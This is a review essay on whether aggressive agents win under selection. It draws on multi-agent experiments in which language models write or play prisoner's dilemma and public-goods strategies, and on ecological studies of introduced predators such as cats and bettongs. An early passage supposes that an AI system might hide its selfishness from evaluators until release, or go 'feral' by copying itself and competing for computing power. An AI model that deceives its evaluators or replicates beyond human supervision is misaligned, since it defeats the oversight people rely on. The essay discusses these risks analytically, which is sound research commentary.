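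In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed the dogs that bit, or didn't breed from them. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this standard AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because a company decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced, and companies have reasons to discard systems that deceive or disobey.

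Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves companies little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines and the builders of nuclear reactors also faced fierce competition, yet air travel and reactors became safer because customers and regulators punished accidents. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and so can go wrong in more ways, and because even its makers don't understand its inner workings. But breeders were able to produce tame dogs without knowing anything about DNA.

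The comparison with domestication works only if people can see what they are selecting. A breeder soon finds out which dogs bite, whereas an AI system that understood how people were judging it could hide its selfishness until after its release. Boudry and Friederich object that such a system would have to be selfish already, so selection can't be what made it selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't make the outcome much less worrying. They also warn that a domesticated system may not be safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies will want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete for computing power without human supervision.

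The two sides disagree mainly about who will do the selecting. In most of the simulations, nobody selects for good behaviour and whatever scores highest spreads, which is close to the feral case.

### Twelve players, three attitudes

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They requested 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies from each model and had ChatGPT-4o turn them into computer programs. They did this with three styles of request. The first described the game, the second had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and the third disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic scientists sharing their findings, so the researchers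 changed the scientists to commercial engineers.

The next simulations used populations of 12 players, each with one of three attitudes. For every match, a player draws a strategy at random from the 25 with its attitude. Everyone plays everyone else for 1,000 rounds, using the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The simulation then copies one player, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until only one attitude remains. If attitude made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would be about equal to its starting share of the population. Aggression would then win about 33% of runs if all three attitudes started with equal shares, and about 67% if it started with eight of the 12 players.

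Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's Gemini models, 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and ran each condition 500 times instead of 100. Both experiments included a version with errors, in which every move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which aggression took over, from the lowest to the highest combination of model and request:

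| Starting population | Expected by chance | ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The four newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no errors | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| Equal shares, errors | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| Eight of twelve aggressive, no errors | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| Eight of twelve aggressive, errors | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggression did worse than chance in every combination, even when it started with a large majority. With errors and an aggressive majority, it scored above 67% in three of the newer models' twelve combinations in the published figures (two according to the paper's text), and all three involved the Gemini models.

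The average scores per round explain much of this. These are for the plain request, without errors:

| | ChatGPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 1.89 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 2.98 |

ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies beat its cooperative ones by 2.09 to 1.55. But a lone aggressor among eleven cooperators averages only 2.09, while the cooperators average 2.87 because they mostly play each other. A lone cooperator among eleven aggressors averages 1.55 to their 1.84. Each side can therefore keep the other out once it is common enough. When eight of the twelve players are aggressive and the rest are split between cooperative and neutral, all three attitudes average about 1.94. Aggression took over in 66% of the runs that began with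 this mix, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies were much less successful. They never cooperated with each other, so they averaged 1 in those matches, but they cooperated in about 30% of rounds with cooperative opponents. In a population with eight aggressors, a cooperative player averages 2.19 and an aggressive one 1.32. Aggression took over in only 12% of these runs. Even a single cooperator among eleven aggressors would average 1.89 to their 1.08. Tit-for-tat players had to arrive in a small group to spread among constant defectors, but here one peaceful newcomer is enough to start changing the population.

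### What the cooperative strategies did when attacked

The word "cooperative" is misleading, because most of these strategies retaliate when an opponent defects. Willis and colleagues observed that the cooperative and neutral strategies tended to open by cooperating and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. The newer models' strategies behaved similarly. When GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive and cooperative strategies played each other, the aggressive ones cooperated in 2.5% of rounds and the cooperative ones in 2.6%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 62.9% and 63%. For all four newer models, the cooperative strategies matched their aggressive opponents' cooperation rate almost exactly, but cooperated nearly all the time with each other.

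These experiments therefore test conditional peace, and they favour retaliators in a way that real conflicts may not. In a match of 1,000 rounds, a defector who exploits tit-for-tat once and then faces retaliation averages 1.004 points per round, so the first attack gains almost nothing, and it can't kill the victim or take its land.

Errors weaken conditional peace, as they weakened tit-for-tat in the older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 with each other when nobody made mistakes and 2.07 when 10% of moves went wrong. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors also make aggression harder to detect, because a player who breaks a long run of cooperation may have done so by accident rather than to exploit its partner. The case for retaliating is then less clear, so a restrained aggressor can get away with more.

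Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies usually made aggressive strategies more successful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their share of wins from a majority start rose from 12% to 59%. The rewritten strategies did better by becoming less aggressive. Their average score with each other rose from 1.00 to 2.43, which required cooperating in about half of all rounds or more. A population they took over would therefore still have aggressive instructions but would often cooperate.

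Zúñiga Bolívar found large differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced aggressive takeovers most often, and GPT-5.4 Mini produced cooperative ones most often, in up to 70% of runs. It is hard to say why, because each of the newer models turned its own strategies into code, and some of the differences may reflect programming skill. Every result comes from one set of 75 strategies for each model and request, and another set might behave differently. By late 2026 companies had released models stronger than any of these, which might write better aggressive strategies.

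The simulations also end too early to show what happens in the long run. An attitude that disappears can't return, and no new strategies arise. In the models of repeated dealings, peace broke down because unconditional cooperators slowly multiplied until defectors could exploit them. This can't happen among twelve players who draw from a fixed list.

### Games without retaliation

If players meet only once, nobody can punish a defector. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do in this situation. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a common fund. The models chose their moves directly instead of writing strategies.

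The newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, released in 2024, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others gained at its expense. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged −0.13 and the whole group averaged 0.07. In a simulation where users moved to whichever models scored best, GPT-4o disappeared and the group average fell to 0.02.

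Pessimists expect this outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma predicts it for cooperators who can't retaliate. But GPT-4o is an odd example of a peaceful player. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it identified the better move but still chose at random to stay unpredictable, so some of its cooperation may have been poor play.

The results changed completely when the researchers added ways to make cooperation worthwhile. One was repeating the game, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Another was a mediator that players could ask to move for them. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the mediator announces that it will cooperate when both players use it and defect otherwise, a player whose partner uses it gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 by acting alone.

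The experiments also included contracts. If both players agree that a defector must pay a cooperator 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and its partner with 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

| Rules of the game | Average payoff among all six | Average after users switch to the best scorers |
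|---|---|---|
| Single meeting | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection for high scores eliminated the most cooperative model in single meetings but produced nearly full cooperation under the other rules. It evidently favours whatever the rules reward, not aggression in itself, which supports Boudry and Friederich's point about airlines.

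Contracts and mediators both need someone to carry them out, so they amount to outside protection. Repetition needs no enforcer, and it worked almost as well once users had abandoned the weaker models. But calling any of these models peaceful would be an exaggeration. They cooperated because it benefited them, as their stated reasons mostly confirm, and they defected when the rules allowed it.

### Hundreds of agents and the imitation of success

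Retaliation is also difficult in a large group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 people who each use an AI assistant. Each person picks one of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and tells it to be either "collective" or "selfish". The assistants then play in groups of 4 or 64. They can see how many members cooperated in the last round but not which ones.

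In one of the three games, each player can put one unit into a common fund, which doubles before the group shares it equally. A contributor gets back half of their own unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64, so larger groups make selfishness more tempting. They also make retaliation less precise, because a player who stops contributing in order to punish one free rider hurts the other 62 members as well.

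After playing, each user compares results with another user and may copy that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying is 50% if both did equally well and rises to about 73% if the other user did better by the largest margin the games allow. Even this mild preference for success left only 9% to 19% of users in the large groups of 64 with collective assistants after 2,000 generations, depending on the game. The population's total payoff was between 4% and 23% of the way from the worst possible to the best.

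Groups of 4 did better. Between 18% and 56% of users kept collective assistants, and total payoffs reached 57% to 91% of the scale. Willis and colleagues think small groups help because some happen to consist entirely of collective assistants. These groups do so well that others copy their members. This is assortment again, but produced by chance rather than by similar agents seeking each other out.

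None of the 512 users dies or leaves. The collective assistants disappear because their owners see selfish ones doing better and switch, which makes this one of the clearest examples of a population losing its peacefulness through imitation alone. Real users might switch less readily, because brands, habits and perhaps conscience also influence them, and the simulation leaves these out.

The instructions didn't fully determine how the strategies behaved. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated fairly often in the common-fund game until the final round, so groups made up entirely of them still did well. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies did nearly as badly as possible in the same game, even though that model had produced the most cooperative strategies of the four in the two-player contests.

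This kind of free riding can also do damage outside simulations. The same researchers mention automated programs that collect training data for language models. These programs competed to download from small code-hosting websites and sent so many requests that they accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

### Warning the next victim

Gossip can warn others about an aggressor who moves from one victim to the next. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested gossip with a game in which one agent can give up an amount c to give another agent a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't repay the favour. In the next round, the agent that chose whether to help can receive help from a stranger.

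Without any information about past behaviour, refusing to help is always the better choice. If recipients tell everyone how they were treated, donors can refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation. In that case, an agent that refuses to help saves c now but loses b in the next round. Helping is worthwhile as long as b, discounted for the delay, is at least c.

The test covered GPT-4o Mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, LLaMA 4 Maverick, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without step-by-step reasoning. All eight were told to look after their own interests. Without gossip, six never helped, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 36%. With gossip, helping rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning.

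Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that never helped anyone. The others helped it less and less as reports of its behaviour spread. In another test, two such agents praised each other and spread lies about everyone else. Most models still earned more than the liars, because they checked what they heard against their own experience.

*CoopEval* reports weaker results for reputation. When its agents changed partners every round but could see a new partner's record, they achieved only 23% to 32% of the possible gain from cooperation. This may be because the record was only a list of moves. Zhu and colleagues' agents passed on judgements in words, and cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the words with a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Those agents also had more reason to care about future rounds, because they valued each one at 99% of the one before, while *CoopEval*'s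 agents had only an 80% chance of another round.

Shunning a defector is easy in the gossip game because it saves the donor money. Helping the victim of an invasion is harder. The neutral Greek cities knew what Athens had done to Melos, but acting on the news would have meant fighting Athens. Zhu and colleagues also never let successful agents replace unsuccessful ones, so their experiment shows that gossip can isolate an aggressor, but not that it would stop aggression from spreading.

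### Programs that copy themselves

In all these experiments, researchers decided what counted as an attack and how success led to copying. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, left more of this to evolution. They used no language models, only 16,384 programs that each began as a string of 32 random bytes, and they repeatedly paired these programs. A program could reproduce only by writing its own code over its partner's. None could do this at first, but self-copying programs soon appeared by chance and spread.

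Every program receives 24 units of energy in each period, and each instruction uses one. The shortest self-copying program the researchers could write needs 11 instructions, which leaves 13 units. Programs can also steal energy, but a fifth of what they take is lost. If a program steals 16 units from one that doesn't steal, the researchers' formula gives the thief a gain of 25.8 and the victim a loss of 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8, less than the 13 each would keep if neither did. Stealing leaves a program with more energy whatever its partner does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

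Stealing stayed rare even though the programs had no memory and met at random, conditions in which defectors usually win. Jha and colleagues explain that theft wastes the energy both programs need to run, and thieves often can't finish copying themselves. Programs that don't steal build up energy, which also makes them run faster, so they can stop a thief halfway through and overwrite it.

It is doubtful that the winners should be called peaceful. They don't steal, but they reproduce by erasing whoever they meet, which is a plain case of Schmookler's outcome of destruction. The researchers warn that cooperation here doesn't mean harmlessness. Their result shows that aggressors can limit their own spread by wrecking a resource they depend on, but it provides little evidence about what happens to programs that leave others alone.

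To find out why the thieves failed, the researchers built a simpler model with fixed payoffs. When two cooperators meet, each gains 2, and when two defectors meet, each loses 0.5. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. Whichever has more energy is more likely to copy itself over the other. Defectors take over if the model compares their energy after the encounter, because the energy they have just stolen counts, but cooperators take over if it compares their energy before the encounter.

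Conquest often looks more like the first case, because an army that can feed itself from captured stores or recruit captured men can use its gains in the next battle. Land that supports soldiers has a similar effect in Fearon's model of concessions. Aggression is less dangerous when the gains arrive too late to affect the fight.

When the timing could evolve, cooperators won if two defectors lost energy or broke even when they met. If two defectors gained energy, cooperators survived alongside them. When energy was plentiful in some places and scarce in others, populations that mixed at random stayed simple and poor, while populations whose programs met only their neighbours developed efficient programs in the rich areas and spread from there.

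## Predators introduced to unprepared prey

An animal that keeps watch for predators has less time to eat. In the hawk-dove table, a retaliator loses nothing by staying ready to fight, but real animals' defences use up time and energy every day, even if nothing ever attacks them. On islands without predators, many species gradually lost their defences. People then arrived with rats, cats and other hunters, and a great many island species died out. These extinctions don't prove that a defenceless population is bound to die out when it meets an aggressor.

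### How unused defences disappear

Naturalists have noticed since Darwin's time that many island animals barely react to danger, a trait biologists call island tameness. *From tameness to wariness*, a 2017 study of lizards on a Mediterranean island, explains it as a trade-off. A nervous lizard misses chances to feed and mate, but it makes up for this by living longer where predators are common. Where there are no predators, bolder lizards leave more offspring, and the nervousness fades over the generations.

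Prey can lose their antipredator behaviour quickly. *In situ predator conditioning of naive prey prior to reintroduction* (Blumstein, Letnic and Moseby, 2019) cites an endangered species that lost it within 13 generations on an island. According to *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* (Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic, 2015), species that evolved without predators may also be flightless, smell strongly, have noisy young or leave their nests unguarded.

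Ecologists call prey naive if they don't recognise that a new predator is dangerous, or if they recognise the danger but respond in the wrong way. Moseby and colleagues also describe prey that respond correctly but die anyway because the predator is a better hunter. Ecologists count this as a level of naivety too, but it is really just weakness. Experience can teach an animal to fear cats, but it may not make the animal fast enough to escape one.

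Living on an island doesn't always make animals tame. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* (Hayes, Person and colleagues, 2024) compared 10 rattlesnakes from Santa Catalina Island, off California, with 20 from the mainland. Hayes and colleagues expected the island snakes to be milder. Instead, these snakes tried to bite 4.7 times as often, took about twice as long to catch and injected about twice as much venom for their size. Catalina has few birds of prey, but for two centuries it has had dense populations of foxes, cats, pigs and hoofed animals that trample snakes. The researchers think these animals best explain the snakes' behaviour. If so, the snakes kept or even strengthened their defences because they still needed them. However, the sample is small, and nobody measured how the snakes behaved before people brought in the cats and pigs.

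### What killed the species that died out

Introduced predators can cause enormous losses. The brown tree snake wiped out or severely reduced most of the 25 bird species living on Guam. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, people released the rosy predator snail on many Pacific islands to control the introduced giant African land snail. The predator also ate native snails, and a third of the species in one family, the Partulidae, are now extinct.

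Sax and Gaines (2008), in *Species Invasions and Extinction*, compared extinctions caused by newcomers that kill natives directly with those caused by newcomers that compete for their food or space. They examined 204 extinct vertebrates with listed causes. Predation, which they defined broadly to include disease and hunting by people, was the only cause for 69 of them, about a third. Competition was never the only cause, and it contributed to 18 extinctions, or 9%.

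Competition from foreign plants has also caused few native extinctions on oceanic islands, even though the number of plant species there has roughly doubled. Sax and Gaines found almost exactly one established foreign plant species for every native one.

The Intergovernmental Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for governments, published a much larger review in 2023. Ecologists call the spread of a newly arrived species an "invasion", and IPBES calls a species invasive if it also does documented harm. The *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%.

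In the review, invasive species harm native ones through competition in 24% of reported cases and through predation in 18%. These figures are compatible with Sax and Gaines's findings about competition because the review includes any harm, such as slower growth or fewer young, while Sax and Gaines counted only extinctions. Competition can be a common source of harm and still rarely cause extinction. Predation also becomes more common than competition if it includes grazing, which accounts for another 12% of cases.

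Other work supports the view that predators are the main danger. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) concludes that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions. In the full IPBES chapter, *Impacts of invasive alien species on nature, nature's contributions to people* (2023), Bacher, Galil and colleagues examine 186 extinctions in which invasive species were a significant cause. Rodents and cats contributed to more than a third of them, and 90% happened on islands. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* (2016) found that rats, cats, pigs, and the group of mustelids and mongooses explained most of the variation in where threatened vertebrates had been lost from islands.

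These figures are less precise than they look. Bacher and colleagues point out that experts often have to judge the cause of an extinction from little evidence, especially before the 1950s. Most of the species also suffered from hunting or farming. But the official list may miss many victims. One reassessment attributed at least 134 extinctions to the rosy predator snail alone.

Many introduced species do no such damage. People have established more than 37,000 species outside their native ranges, and biologists have documented harm from about 3,500 of them. Only 218, or about six in every thousand of the total, are known to have wiped out a native population. The true number is surely higher, but extermination is still a rare result of contact between species.

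Whether a native species survives an invader depends heavily on where it lives. Bacher and colleagues observe that the species driven extinct often had small ranges they couldn't leave, such as an island, a mountain range or a lake. In the sea, invasive species have caused 282 documented local extinctions but no known global one. This may be partly because marine species face fewer fixed borders, although extinctions are also harder to detect underwater.

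### Are the other extinctions only delayed?

Competition may look harmless only because it is slow. Sax and Gaines themselves ask whether the small number of plant extinctions hides an "extinction debt", meaning species that are still alive but bound to die out.

Suppose a native plant has 10,000 individuals, and a predator or disease halves its numbers every year. Fewer than one will be left after 14 years. A competitor that instead reduces the population by 2% a year would take about 456 years to do the same, and about 176 plants would remain after two centuries. A botanist who visited then would record that the species had survived, although it was still declining at the same rate.

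The IPBES review reports that some invasive species begin to spread only long after they arrive. Their present effects are therefore smaller than their eventual ones.

This resembles Schmookler's claim that weaker ways of life can last for centuries before selection removes them, and it can be just as hard to refute. For plants, at least, researchers can test whether the debt is real by checking whether the native population keeps shrinking. If it falls and then levels off, the competitor has taken some of its space but isn't eliminating it. Species counts can't distinguish these outcomes, so the low number of extinctions from competition is encouraging but not conclusive.

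### Bettongs, bilbies and a few cats

Counts of extinct species also can't show whether the victims might have adapted if there had been fewer predators. Biologists have tested this at Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve of 123 square kilometres in South Australia. They worked mainly with the burrowing bettong, a marsupial weighing about 1.6 kg that lives in shared burrows, but also with the greater bilby, a larger, long-eared marsupial that still lives wild in the northwest. Bettongs once lived across more than 60% of mainland Australia, but foxes and cats wiped them out there. Bettongs survived on three islands, where rising seas had cut them off from ground predators about 7,000 years ago.

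In late 2014 the researchers moved 352 bettongs and 47 bilbies into a 26-square-kilometre paddock with one neutered cat. They added five more cats the following winter. By April 2017 there were about 858 bettongs, according to Arid Recovery's *Prey Naivety*, and nearly 80% of the females caught had young in the pouch. Cameras recorded more than ten times as much bilby activity as in 2015.

After 18 months with cats, the bettongs fled from an approaching person sooner than bettongs in a paddock without cats, and they came to feeding stations more slowly. They also had larger hind feet.

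The bettongs survived because there were too few cats to hold their population down, not because they became wary. Blumstein and colleagues report that over the first 89 weeks bettongs survived about as well with the cats as without them, even though they had started out naive. The low number of cats gave the bettongs time to change, but the experiment with the growing population doesn't show how much the change helped them.

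*Cat exposure makes bilbies smart!* (Ross, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers put 21 bilbies that had lived with cats and 21 that hadn't into another paddock, which held ten cats. (Blumstein and colleagues give the numbers of bilbies as 23 and 24.) The experienced bilbies were more likely to survive the next 40 days. When the researchers filmed bilbies in a pen, the experienced ones moved less and spent more time under cover.

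The difference in survival was only just statistically significant, and 40 days is a short time. It is also unclear whether individual bilbies had learned anything. The cats might instead have killed the careless ones during the previous two years, leaving a more cautious population. This may not matter for the survival of the species, but it would mean that many bilbies had to die for the population to adapt.

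### When the prey did not adapt in time

In an earlier attempt in the same paddock, the researchers released 66 bettongs in 2008, and the bettongs lived alongside some cats for three years. A single fox got in between December 2011 and February 2012, and by March 2013 every bettong was gone. Blumstein and colleagues suggest that foxes are more dangerous than cats because they are bigger and tend to kill more than they eat.

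Cats can be just as destructive to smaller prey. In *Cats are a key threatening factor to the survival of local populations*, Tuft, Legge and colleagues (2021) released native pale field rats into enclosures in the tropical north, some open to cats. Two cats killed 17 of the 18 rats they could reach. Rats in the protected enclosure were 6.2 times as likely to survive.

The later bettong experiments were also discouraging. Bannister, Letnic and colleagues (2021), in *Individual traits influence survival of a reintroduced marsupial*, tested whether living with cats for at least three years would help bettongs survive in a new paddock. In the first release, the new paddock had 0.41 cats per square kilometre, within the normal range for Australia. Only 4 of 39 tracked bettongs were alive after about 100 days. Three of them had lived with cats before and one hadn't, too small a difference to show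 that the experience helped.

The team then removed most of the cats, leaving 0.11 per square kilometre, and tried again. Of 48 bettongs, 19 survived for about 250 days, 9 with experience of cats and 10 without. Nearly all 48 were alive at 100 days, but after day 200 many died within a month, even though the cats were no more active than before. Bannister and colleagues suggest that other prey may have become scarce, or that a cat may have learned to hunt bettongs or grown large enough to do so.

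Three years is at most about four bettong generations, so the bettongs may have needed longer. The groups were also too small to reveal a modest benefit. Bettongs with larger hind feet did survive longer in the second release, and bettongs that had lived with cats had larger feet on average. But Bannister and colleagues also consider the possibility that bettongs are "outgunned" and that no amount of caution will save them.

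Judging by tracks, the bettong population's growth to 858 didn't last either. The cats in that paddock bred, and their density at one point reached 1.84 per square kilometre, almost ten times the 2015 level. Between the two releases, in 2017 and 2018, bettong tracks there fell from 122 to 19 per kilometre. The cats probably contributed, but there was also a drought, and bettong tracks had become less common in the cat-free source paddocks too.

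Even if bettongs become wary, they might forget. Moseby, Blumstein and colleagues (2024, *In situ predator exposure creates some persistent anti-predator behaviours*) put bettongs that had lived with cats and bettongs that had not together in a small paddock without predators. Some differences between the groups lasted up to seven months. The bettongs that had lived with cats gave fewer alarm calls, which might attract a predator, and looked up more often when they smelled cat while feeding. But 21 of the 27 measures showed no difference, and on one the cat-exposed bettongs seemed less wary, spending less time under cover. With only about a dozen animals in each group, the study could easily have missed small effects. Every attempt to establish bettongs outside predator-proof fences has failed.

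### What decides the result

The number of predators seems to matter most, especially compared with the number of prey. These are the main releases for which the number of cats is known:

| Animals released | Cats | Prey per cat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 bettongs, 2014 | 1, then about 5 | 352, then at least 70 | About 858 after two and a half years |
| 50 bettongs, 2018 | About 4 | 12 | 19 of 48 tracked alive after about 250 days |
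| 18 native rats | 2 | 9 | Cats killed 17 |
| 42 bilbies, 2017 | 10 | About 4 | Cats killed almost no experienced bilbies after the first week |
| 40 bettongs, 2017 | About 15 | Fewer than 3 | 4 of 39 tracked alive after about 100 days |

A cat can eat only so much, so a large population may replace its losses while a small one can't. The table is only suggestive, since the places, years and species differ, and the experienced bilbies did better than expected from their low ratio. In an earlier trial that Bannister led outside the fences, releasing many bettongs at once to overwhelm predators didn't improve the bettongs' chances. The kind of predator also matters, as the single fox of 2012 shows.

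In the hawk-dove game, hawks stop spreading once they meet each other too often. A predator that lives on one kind of prey has a similar limit, because it goes hungry when that prey is scarce. Introduced predators often escape this limit by eating other prey. Rabbits, which people also brought to Australia, can keep cats well fed while the cats kill the last few bettongs.

Time matters because prey can learn or evolve defenses only if some of them survive. Bilbies have lived with dingoes for at least 3,000 years, and even bilbies that had never met a predator were warier when researchers put dog droppings outside their burrows. They ignored cat droppings, probably because bilbies have lived alongside cats for less than 200 years. The bettongs came from islands where they had met no ground predators for about 7,000 years. This difference in history may explain why living with cats helped the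 bilbies but not the bettongs, although bilbies are also harder to find because they tend to live alone and change burrows often.

A refuge can provide that time. Tuft and colleagues found that rats survived longer where the ground cover was denser. Bettongs still exist only because foxes and cats never reached three islands. But such refuges are becoming less secure, as Schmookler would expect. Biologists now record about 200 newly established foreign species every year, and invasive species have eliminated local populations of 240 native species inside protected areas.

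People can also protect prey by keeping predators out of a refuge. Over the past century, 88% of attempts to remove invasive species from islands succeeded. But the protected animals stay naive about predators, or become more so, and depend on the fence. In one predator-free paddock at Arid Recovery, bettongs multiplied from 30 to about 1,500 in 17 years and began to damage the vegetation, but a single fox getting in could have reversed that growth.

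### Why prey are poor stand-ins for peaceful peoples

A bettong that fails to run from a cat doesn't know what a cat is, which is different from being peaceful. A peaceful people can still watch its neighbours carefully, whereas island animals have lost their vigilance and often their ability to escape. Their extinctions are therefore better evidence of the danger of being unprepared than of the danger of being peaceful.

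Bettongs aren't especially gentle either. Males fight each other, and the 2024 experiment recorded aggressive calls from females, but none of this helped them against cats. Bannister and colleagues add that in Australia even native predators are vulnerable to introduced ones. Testing the pessimistic argument would require comparing peaceful and aggressive victims of similar strength. These cases come close to that comparison, and in them aggressive habits gave no reliable protection.

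A cat also differs from most human attackers because it wants to eat its victim. It can't accept tribute or trade, and it has no use for a living bettong that gives up half its territory. The two therefore can't reach the kind of bargain Fearon describes, which leaves both sides better off than fighting. Fighting between similar species over food or nesting sites is closer to human conflict, because the loser can survive by moving away.

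The successful adaptations are also evidence against Schmookler's claim about imitation. Bilbies that survived among cats hid more and moved less, which made them harder to kill without making them more like cats.

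## Aggressive neighbours in the wild: bluebirds, squirrels, chimpanzees and baboons

A blue tit that loses its nest hole to a great tit is still alive and can look for another. Whether its species survives alongside great tits depends on how much food and space they leave. Ecologists have studied this kind of competition since the 1920s with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised separately.

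### How much crowding a species can bear

Suppose A is the number of animals in an aggressive species and B is the number in its rival. Alone, each species would grow until it reached its carrying capacity, the number its surroundings can support. If that is 100 for both, the equations look like this:

- Growth of A = r<sub>A</sub> × A × [1 − (A + 0.6B)/100]
- Growth of B = r<sub>B</sub> × B × [1 − (B + bA)/100]

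Here r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the growth rates when there is plenty of room. The 0.6 means an extra B slows A's growth 0.6 times as much as an extra A would. The coefficient b is the effect of each aggressor on the rival, including lost food, lost nests and injuries.

When a few B arrive where 100 A already live, the bracket in B's equation is almost exactly 1 − b. If b is 1.3, the bracket is negative and the newcomers die out. A few A arriving among 100 B would increase, because their bracket is 1 − 0.6, which is positive. The aggressor, A, therefore excludes B whatever the starting numbers.

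If b is 0.8, both species grow when they are rare, so neither can eliminate the other. Their numbers settle where both brackets are zero, which means A + 0.6B = 100 and 0.8A + B = 100. This gives about 77 aggressors and 38 of the weaker species. The weaker species loses more than half its numbers but survives indefinitely.

To coexist, each species must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. When their carrying capacities differ, B survives if b is less than B's capacity divided by A's. If the aggressors fight each other so much that their capacity falls from 100 to 70, B can survive even when b is 1.3, because 100/70 is about 1.43. The populations then settle at about 45 aggressors and 41 rivals. As in the hawk-dove game, aggressors leave more room for others when they also hurt each other.

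Something like this seems to happen among ants in Okinawa, Japan. In *Measuring competition coefficients in an ant community*, Uematsu, Yamamichi and Tsuji (2025) studied *Diacamma*, the dominant ant by weight at their site. They marked every adult in 24 colonies, released the colonies in bamboo tubes and collected them a week later to count the survivors and weigh the young. Colonies raised fewer young where other ant species were abundant, probably because they competed for the same food. But workers' chances of survival depended only on how many other *Diacamma* colonies were nearby. Overall, competition from its own species reduced a colony's growth about five times as much as competition from other species.

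*Diacamma* colonies steal each other's pupae and put them to work, and the workers violently attack strangers of their own species. They rarely fight ants of other species. The measurements show how other species affect *Diacamma* but not how it affects them, so they cover only half of the condition for coexistence. Still, an aggressor that directs its violence at its own species is a much smaller threat to others.

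### Fights that do not decide who stays

When two species need exactly the same thing, fighting usually speeds up the loser's disappearance. *The evolutionary consequences of interspecific aggression* (Grether, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) reviews the exceptions, most of which involve a species that loses fights but is better at something else. For example, great tits beat blue tits in contests over nest boxes, but blue tits are better at finding food in the breeding season.

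The best-documented exception is two gerbil species in the Negev Desert that eat the same seeds. The larger one wins fights, and the smaller one forages more efficiently when seeds are scarce. Each species prefers the same habitat early in the night when it lives alone, but where both live, the smaller gerbil starts the night elsewhere and visits that habitat later. Researchers confirmed in enclosures that the larger gerbil causes this shift. Without its aggression, ecologists would expect the larger gerbil to die out, because it is worse at finding food. The aggression lets it survive but doesn't eliminate the smaller species.

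More recent field studies suggest that fights are a poor guide to which species is losing territory. In Swiss forests, about one in ten wood warblers sings songs that include sounds typical of a close relative, Bonelli's warbler. Some biologists think such mimicry helps a bird hold territory, because the other species mistakes it for one of its own and the resulting fights keep the two apart. *A test of the mechanistic process behind the convergent agonistic character displacement* (Luepold, Carlotti and Pasinelli, 2024) examined both parts of this idea. Male Bonelli's warblers reacted more aggressively to recordings of the mixed songs, but wood warblers that sang them shared just as much territory with Bonelli's warblers as other wood warblers did.

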